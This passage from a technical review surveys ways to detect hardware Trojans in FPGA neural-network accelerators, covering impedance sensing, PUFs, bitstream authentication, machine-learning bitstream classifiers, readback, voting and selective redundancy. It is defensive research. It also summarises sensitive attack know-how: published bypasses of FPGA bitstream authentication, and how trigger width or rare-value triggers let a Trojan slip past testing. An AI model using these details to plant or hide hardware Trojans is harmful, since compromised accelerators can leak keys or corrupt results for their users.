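$$|Z|=\frac{1}{2\pi fC}$$

where f is the frequency and C the capacitance. With invented values of 100 nanofarads and 100 megahertz, |Z| is about 0.016 ohms, so a current varying by 1 ampere makes the voltage vary by about 16 millivolts. A Trojan that adds 0.1% to the capacitance reduces this by only 0.016 millivolts. The effect is tiny, but it is there while the Trojan is dormant.

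A new circuit on an FPGA can change the capacitance by connecting cells and wires that were idle before, even though it adds no transistors.

Real power networks contain many capacitors, resistances and inductances, so their impedance varies with frequency in a complicated way. Parts on the circuit board affect the impedance most at low frequencies, and the chip itself affects it most at high ones. *Parasitic Circus* (2024), which concerns tampering with circuit boards, notes that small changes inside a chip tend to be detectable only at gigahertz frequencies.

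Monfared and colleagues used a large AMD FPGA with three programmable dies in one package. They put the measuring circuits on one die, which the owner has to trust, and used them to check the other two. The circuits form 32 blocks, each with a load circuit and a voltage sensor. The load circuits are chains of inverters that switch on and off at a chosen frequency, which makes the shared supply voltage rise and fall. The sensors record the size of these voltage changes.

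Each sensor is a time-to-digital converter. It sends a signal down a chain of delay elements and records how many the signal has passed after a fixed time. If each element delays the signal by 10 picoseconds, the signal passes 50 elements in 500 picoseconds. If a lower voltage makes each delay 2% longer, it passes only 49.

The owner repeats this at many frequencies and stores the readings as a golden signature, then later measures again and compares the new readings with it. The choice of load circuits, sensors and frequencies can vary, much like a PUF's challenge. Choosing three of the 32 load circuits and four of the 32 sensors gives about 178 million combinations, although the owner can use only those recorded in advance. Using each combination only once prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

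### What ChipletQuake detected

Monfared and colleagues ran four tests. In each of them, "traces" are repeated recordings of the sensors.

| What they changed | Where | Traces per set |
|---|---|---|
| The whole design: AES, a Fourier transform or a small convolutional network | Neighbouring die | 500 |
| The number of wires in use between two dies, from 129 to 133 | Interposer | 1,000 |
| The routing of a design, with its function unchanged | Far die | 500 |
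| An AES circuit, with or without a Trojan | Neighbouring die | 500 |

They report that they could distinguish the alternatives in all four. The Trojan, AES-T1100, comes from Trust-Hub, a public collection of sample Trojans, and leaks the encryption key through the circuit's power use. To decide whether two sets of traces differed, they used Welch's t-test:

$$t=\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}$$

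Here x̄ is the average reading in each set, s the standard deviation and n the number of traces in each set. They counted a result above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a real difference. With 500 traces in each set, the averages need to differ by only 0.28 standard deviations to reach 4.5. Comparing two sets from the clean AES circuit gave results between −4.5 and 4.5. A second statistical measure separated the infected circuit from the clean one by a wide margin.

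Monfared and colleagues do not give a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the Trojan's size, and they describe only one FPGA. If random noise were the only cause of differences, about one comparison in 150,000 would exceed the 4.5 threshold. But the t-test can show only that two sets of readings differ, not that a Trojan caused the difference.

The routing test showed that rearranging a design's wires changes its signature. The researchers don't say whether the AES circuit kept the same placement and routing when they added the Trojan. If the design software rearranged the circuit, some of the measured difference may have come from the new routing. An attacker who edits a finished bitstream can leave the original wiring almost untouched, which would probably produce a smaller change in the signature.

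The wiring test has a similar limitation, because the researchers changed how many existing wires the design used rather than physically altering the interposer. Using four more wires also changes the circuits at each end, which may have contributed to the result.

### Does InterPUF detect Trojans or identify parts?

*InterPUF* mainly identifies parts. It combines its PUF's stable response bits into a hash, and during enrolment each die in the package links its secret identity to that hash. Later, the interposer and the die jointly check the link without revealing their secrets to each other. A counterfeit die should fail this check because it lacks the original's secret identity.

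A genuine die that contains a Trojan would pass, because the system doesn't check what a die computes. Its threat model excludes dies with functional Trojans. The system would therefore not detect a Trojan between an accelerator's PEs, even if it confirmed that the die was genuine.

InterPUF's separate check for altered routes, described earlier, could in principle detect circuitry that slows signals between dies. It might even detect a dormant Trojan if the added circuit always delayed the signals. But the researchers did not evaluate this check, and they expect a Trojan that was inactive at enrolment to show up in later checks when it activates.

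The simulation covered authentication on five synthetic chips and gave a reliability of 98.2%. If that figure applied to every bit of a 256-bit response, the whole response would match the enrolled one only about 1% of the time. Because one wrong bit changes the whole hash, a real system would need to select its most stable bits or correct the errors.

### Clean references and legitimate changes

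Like a PUF check, ChipletQuake can't detect a Trojan that was already present when the owner recorded the golden signature. Ring-oscillator networks have the same problem if the supposedly clean reference chips are infected. Zhang and Tehranipoor suggest using simulated signatures instead, but simulating a design that already contains the Trojan would not help.

ChipletQuake's routing test showed that a new bitstream can change the signature even if the circuit does the same job, so a legitimate update could cause a false alarm. As with a PUF, the owner would need a new clean record after every update.

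A reusable accelerator such as RNA also changes as it runs, with the kernel size and with each image. To check impedance, the owner could pause the accelerator in each of its three modes and record a separate signature for each. To use ring oscillators, the owner would have to run the same test images every time to keep the accelerator's own current comparable. On a shared FPGA, another customer's circuit could disturb either measurement through the common power supply.

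### Temperature and ageing

A change in temperature can be mistaken for a Trojan. If heat slowed every inverter by 1%, a ring oscillator would lose about as many cycles as it did to the 25-gate Trojan. Comparing oscillators with one another cancels a slowdown that affects them all equally, but an accelerator may heat one part of the chip more than another. Zhang and Tehranipoor kept their FPGAs at 25 °C, and Monfared and colleagues do not report testing different temperatures.

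Taking more traces doesn't solve this. With 5,000 traces in each set, the t-test would flag a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations, so it could detect a smaller Trojan but would also flag a smaller change in temperature. The owner could record clean signatures at several temperatures and compare each new measurement with the closest one. Accepting a wider range of readings would also reduce false alarms, but would make small Trojans easier to miss.

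Ageing is harder to allow for because the owner can't return the chip to its original condition. Transistors slow down with use, and the sensors may age at a different rate from the accelerator. Updating the golden signature periodically would account for this drift, but the new signature could also include the effect of a Trojan added since the last update. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) question the reliability of FPGA anti-tamper sensors more generally, partly because temperature and ageing affect them.

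### Tests on neural-network accelerators

None of these methods has been shown to detect a Trojan in an accelerator's PE interconnect. Zhang and Tehranipoor used an encryption circuit, Li and colleagues simulated standard test circuits, and *InterPUF* concerns wiring between dies. ChipletQuake's tests included a small convolutional network without a Trojan, but only to distinguish it from other designs.

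Some work does address accelerators. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (2026) cites a 2026 article by Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi on using power measurements to detect Trojans in AI accelerators. In *UniGuard* (2024), Yan, Qiu and Zhang placed a time-to-digital converter beside NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from Nvidia, and reported 94.0% accuracy in detecting attacks. The attacks targeted the neural network, using methods such as manipulated images and backdoors from poisoned training data, and the hardware itself contained no Trojan.

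Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori (2026) describe the closest experiment on altered hardware in *Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring*. They placed voltage sensors beside three accelerators generated by FINN, then flipped between 1% and 10% of the network's weights or forced signals between its layers to stay at 0 or 1. Such faults change the values in the network, and therefore how much its circuits switch.

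A single inference was often too noisy to judge, so the detector combined several. In one example, it flagged 95% of faulty inferences but also 36% of clean ones. If the errors were independent, requiring nine flags in 11 inferences would lower the false-alarm rate to about 0.3% and still catch about 98% of persistent faults.

Meyers and colleagues achieved a detection rate above 99% for nearly all the faults they tried. The exception was a fault that flipped 1% of the weights in the largest network, which the detector couldn't find in an acceptable time. That fault lowered the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Detecting the other weight faults took between three and 43 inferences, depending on the network and the number of flipped weights. Detecting faults between the layers took at most 25.

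An active interconnect Trojan might produce a similar signal, because wrong sums change the values passed to later layers. The detector would have many inferences in which to find the Trojan if it fired on every 3×3 convolution, but might have just one if it fired only on the attacker's image. While the Trojan was dormant, the network's values would be correct, so this detector would have no fault to find.

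## Which other checks and protections cover what a PUF misses?

A PUF check misses dormant Trojans and those that change weights or output scores. Other checks cover some of these cases. Some examine the design or the bitstream before deployment, and others run while the accelerator is in service.

### Comparing the hardware with the source model

FINN's simulation reset the design before every input, so it missed the Trojan that Ahmed and colleagues built. A better test would run a long sequence of inputs without a reset and compare each result with the output of the same trained network running in software. Ahmed and colleagues have not yet evaluated checkers against their Trojan, though they plan to, so there are no error rates.

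This comparison could find Trojans introduced by a purchased block, an insider or a compiler, and it needs only the quantised model as a reference. But the test has to run long enough to fill any counter that triggers the Trojan. If simulating one inference took a second, a 20-bit counter that counts inferences would take 12 days to fill, so long tests are more practical on a finished board.

The tester should compare scores as well as answers, because the mildest of the six Trojans often changes a score without changing which class wins. FINN's last block outputs only the winning class, so the designer would have to make the scores readable.

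### Why random images rarely reach a 24-bit trigger

A counter fills up no matter what the images show, but an image trigger needs the right bits. Suppose it compares 24 bits at one fixed place with the attacker's pattern, and the tester sends N images of random noise. The chance that at least one image matches is

$$P=1-\left(1-2^{-24}\right)^N$$

A 95% chance of reaching the pattern takes about 50 million images. The CIFAR-10 accelerator that Ahmed and colleagues tested would process them in seven hours, at 1,995 images per second. That is still practical, but every extra bit in the pattern doubles the time. A 32-bit pattern would take about 75 days to reach, and the attacker would need only about two more LUTs to use it.

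Ordinary photographs may do even worse than noise, which matches every pattern equally often, because an attacker can choose a pattern that photographs almost never contain.

A random image is much more likely to match the trigger if the trigger checks every position in the image, as Hou and colleagues' measurements suggest theirs does. A random image of CIFAR-10 size then has about 24,550 chances to match, and roughly 2,050 images give a 95% chance of at least one match. Adding noise images to a test therefore takes little extra work, provided the tester compares the results with software.

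### Looking for logic that the tests never use

A tester can also look for the trigger without setting it off. Sun and colleagues describe unused circuit identification, which flags circuitry that no verification test activates. It suits Trojans in purchased blocks, but it needs a readable design and a thorough set of tests. They don't give error rates for it.

The technique should work on a 24-bit image trigger, because the signal that indicates a match would almost never switch on. Tests that cover all three of RNA's modes would activate a trigger based on kernel size, so the search would not flag it, but the wrong results would expose the Trojan. If the tests left out the 11×11 mode, the search would flag the trigger along with all the legitimate logic that only this mode uses.

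Amgain and colleagues built a trigger from comparisons that are each true for about half of all inputs, and argue that searches for rarely active signals would miss it. But their payload never activated in 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs, so a search for unused logic might still flag the signal that activates the payload.

### Authenticating the bitstream

Bitstream authentication detects changes made during storage and delivery, and it needs no test images. Xilinx (2023) describes two methods for its UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs. The owner can encrypt the bitstream with a secret 256-bit key, using an algorithm that also detects changes, or sign it with a private key under RSA, a public-key signature scheme. With RSA, the chip checks the matching public key against a hash stored in permanent fuses, then uses that key to check the signature.

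According to Xilinx, authentication detects even a single flipped bit. The FPGA then doesn't start, or it loads a fallback bitstream.

The chip must also carry out the check properly. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021) describes an attack on Xilinx's 7-Series and Virtex-6 chips that uses the FPGA itself to decrypt bitstreams and create valid authentication codes for altered ones. Decrypting the bitstream of one Kintex-7 chip took 3 hours and 42 minutes. The flaw is in the silicon, so an update can't fix it.

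In *JustSTART*, Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) bypassed RSA authentication on the newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips. They automatically generated 32,768 variants of a bitstream with an invalid signature, and two started the chip. The attack replaces the command that begins the signature check with ordinary start-up commands. Setting the fuse that requires encryption stops the attack, but setting the one that requires RSA authentication does not.

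### Classifying bitstreams by machine learning

A classifier examines the finished bitstream, so in principle it could find a Trojan inserted at any design stage, including one that the owner unknowingly signed. It needs labelled examples of clean and infected bitstreams, but no clean copy of the design. The bitstream must be unencrypted, because encryption hides the patterns the classifier looks for.

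*Security of FPGA-as-a-Service for Reconfigurable Systems* (Chakrabarty, 2022) converted bitstreams into images and classified them with a convolutional network. The network caught 97.08% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 4.29% of the harmless ones. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, it would flag about 43 harmless files for every malicious file submitted, so it would work better as a first filter than as a final decision.

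*Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems* (Stahle-Smith, 2025) reports a miss rate of 2.86% and a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. The dataset had only 122 bitstreams, all from an encryption circuit and a serial port, so a single error could account for the miss rate.

A larger test gave weaker results. Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration*, used 1,383 bitstreams and tested their classifier on about a fifth of them. It caught 127 infected files and missed seven (5.2%). They don't report the number of false alarms, but their overall score implies about 18 among roughly 143 clean files (13%). Checking one file took 16.4 seconds on a small FPGA board. Most of that time was spent computing statistics, which they estimate would take a dedicated circuit about 46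 milliseconds.

None of their seven design families consists of neural-network accelerators. They also built their infected files from source designs, whereas an attacker who edits a finished bitstream may change much less of the file. Hou and colleagues' Trojan added 228 LUTs, which hold 1,824 bytes of configuration. That is about 0.05% of the average file in this dataset, although the Trojan would also change some routing bits.

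### Reading the configuration back

Once the FPGA is running, the owner can read its configuration and compare it with the original bitstream. AMD's *Bitstream Verify and Readback for FPGAs and MPSoCs* (2026) explains that the software skips the bits marked in a mask file and compares the rest. AMD's *Verification and Readback* (2025) recommends the procedure for finding programming faults and rare bit flips such as those radiation causes. The comparison would also reveal deliberate changes to the bits it checks.

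Like impedance sensing, readback can detect a dormant Trojan. It would also reveal a rerouted wire or a payload hidden inside a MUX's own LUT, both of which the PUF check misses. It can even find changes that don't affect the circuit's logic. Darvishi (2026) explains in *GRACIDIT* that one altered routing bit can attach an unused piece of wire to a signal and slow it down. In earlier measurements that Darvishi cites, single changes of this kind caused delays of 29 to 151 picoseconds.

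The comparison needs a clean bitstream, so it misses a Trojan that a compiler or purchased block put in that bitstream. AMD states that readback doesn't work on chips loaded with encrypted bitstreams, so an UltraScale owner who requires encryption to block the JustSTART attack loses this check. AMD also states that the procedure doesn't apply to its newer Versal chips.

Ender and colleagues note that the chip's internal configuration port still allows readback when the bitstream is encrypted. A circuit on the FPGA could use that port to check the rest of the design, but an attacker who can alter the bitstream might alter the checking circuit too.

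### Replaying images with known answers

After their attack on an encrypted USB drive, Swierczynski and colleagues recommended storing several test inputs in the FPGA design so that the FPGA could test its own encryption at power-up. An accelerator could do the same with a few images and the exact scores they should produce. This would reveal replaced weights that affect every image. It would also reveal an interconnect Trojan triggered by kernel size, if the test used all three sizes.

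A power-up test is a poor way to find a Trojan triggered by a counter, because loading the FPGA normally resets the counter. Repeating the test during operation gives the counter time to rise toward its trigger value, but a Trojan that is active only periodically might still be inactive during the test.

Repeating the same images also produces the same values inside the network every time, so it can't set off the rare-value triggers that Odetola and colleagues designed unless one of those images already does. New images give more chances to set off a trigger, but something outside the accelerator then has to calculate the correct answers.

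### Comparing independent copies and replacing one

Alanwar and colleagues suggest running three versions of a block from different vendors and using the result that at least two agree on. If one version contains a Trojan, the other two outvote it, and the mismatch shows which version is suspect. This would work even on the attacker's image and without a trusted copy. It doesn't help if all three versions pass through the same malicious compiler and receive the same Trojan.

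This approach uses many LUTs. Three serial-port blocks of 26, 28 and 68 LUTs needed 123 in total, including the voting circuit. Three copies of RNA would need more than 253,000. Three encryption blocks needed only 1,153 LUTs together, although one of them used 1,553 on its own. The article doesn't explain the lower total. If the design software merged parts of the blocks, they would no longer be fully independent.

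Accelerators from different vendors might also round numbers differently, so the outputs of clean copies could differ. The voting circuit would have to allow for small differences, or the vendors would have to agree on the exact arithmetic.

Alanwar and colleagues measured the overhead of voting but left testing how well it detects Trojans to future work. They used an infected block to test a method with lower overhead, which picks one of three copies at random for each output. With a Trojan that was always active, 30% of the outputs were wrong. Choosing copies less often after they disagreed with the others reduced this to 2%. When the Trojan was active only every other cycle, the improvement was much smaller, from 15% to 10%. A Trojan that fires once a month would hardly affect how often each copy is chosen.

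Once voting has identified a suspect block, the owner can replace it by partial reconfiguration, which rewrites one region of the FPGA while the rest keeps running. In experiments, this took 400 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 5 to 6 seconds for the whole chip. The replacement has to be clean, because reloading the infected file would bring the Trojan back.

The replacement files also need protection. Xilinx says its RSA authentication doesn't work with partial reconfiguration. According to the documentation that Ender and colleagues cite, a chip that started from an RSA-authenticated bitstream accepts partial updates only through the internal port, and only if they are neither encrypted nor authenticated. An attacker who reached that port could use the repair mechanism to insert a Trojan.

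### Protecting only the most vulnerable parts

Sun and colleagues at the University of Southampton tried to avoid the overhead of copying everything. They built accelerators for three small networks (MobileNet V2, ShuffleNet V2 and GhostNet) trained to recognise traffic signs. They then put a Trojan in one PE at a time to see which layers were most vulnerable.

The Trojan's payload depended on the type of layer. In convolution, batch-normalisation and fully connected layers, it made a multiplier less precise. In layers using ReLU6, which limits values to between 0 and 6, it let values go outside that range. In max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several values, it selected the smallest. The classification layer uses a similar circuit to choose the highest score, so the same payload would make it choose the lowest.

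"Important" PEs process the centre of the image, where the sign usually is. These are the error rates on the full set of 43 sign types, using the larger of two MobileNet versions:

| Attacked part | MobileNet V2 | ShuffleNet V2 | GhostNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Convolution | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| Batch normalisation | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Fully connected | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Max pooling, other PEs | 11% | 11% | 10% |
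| Max pooling, important PEs | 16% | 24% | 25% |
| ReLU6, other PEs | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReLU6, important PEs | 73% | 88% | 91% |
| Classification | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The convolution layers look robust partly because this Trojan only made their multiplications less precise. Hou and colleagues reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing by changing which products a convolution adds up. The difference between layers therefore depends partly on the payload the researchers chose for each one.

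Sun and colleagues used these results to design two defences. Selective hardware redundancy makes three copies of each vulnerable PE and takes a majority vote. It covers classification, ReLU6 and the important max-pooling PEs, and corrects errors immediately. It enlarged the accelerators by 6% to 10%, compared with 99% for voting on every PE.

The defence that adds less hardware shares two checking PEs among many others of the same type. They repeat the work of one PE at a time, and if the results differ, a spare takes over. This enlarged the accelerators by only 0.2% to 0.4% and also covered the remaining max-pooling PEs. A full round of checks takes 52 to 148 clock cycles, depending on the network. A Trojan that stays active would soon be detected, but one active for only a few cycles could finish before its PE is checked.

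An attacker who knows about the defence would attack an unprotected part. With hardware redundancy, the error rate under the worst remaining attack was 9% to 14%, or three to seven percentage points above normal. With the shared checkers, it was 5% to 14%, or zero to five points above normal. The shared-checker figures equal the highest error rates from the earlier attacks on the unprotected layers. They would be much higher if the attacker used a more damaging payload on those layers, such as one that drops kernel rows.

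The study assumes that the attacker can modify only one PE. It measured accuracy in software that emulated the hardware, and one of its two datasets had only 180 test images. The defences don't address Trojans that leak data.

Checking PEs would not necessarily detect an interconnect Trojan either. If a MUX sends the wrong value to a PE and the checking PEs receive the same value, all of them calculate the same wrong result. To catch the error, the checker would have to obtain the correct input separately. Altered weights cause the same problem.

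### Coverage of each check

In the table below, the "Dormant" and "Triggered" columns show whether a check can detect a Trojan in that state. The last three columns show whether the check covers the part of the accelerator named in the heading, under the same conditions. The table leaves out partial reconfiguration, which replaces a block without testing it.

| Check | Dormant | Triggered | Interconnect | Weights | Output scores |
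|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUF on the control bits | No | If active during the check | Flipped control bits only | No | No |
| Long comparison with the source model | No | If the test sets it off | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search for unused logic | If no test activates it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bitstream authentication | If added after signing | If added after signing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bitstream classifier | Possibly | Possibly | Untested | Untested | Untested |
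| Configuration readback | If absent from the reference bitstream | If absent from the reference bitstream | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replayed test images | No | If active during the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent copies with voting | No | If most copies are clean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selective protection | No | If it affects a protected PE | Untested | No | Classification layer only |
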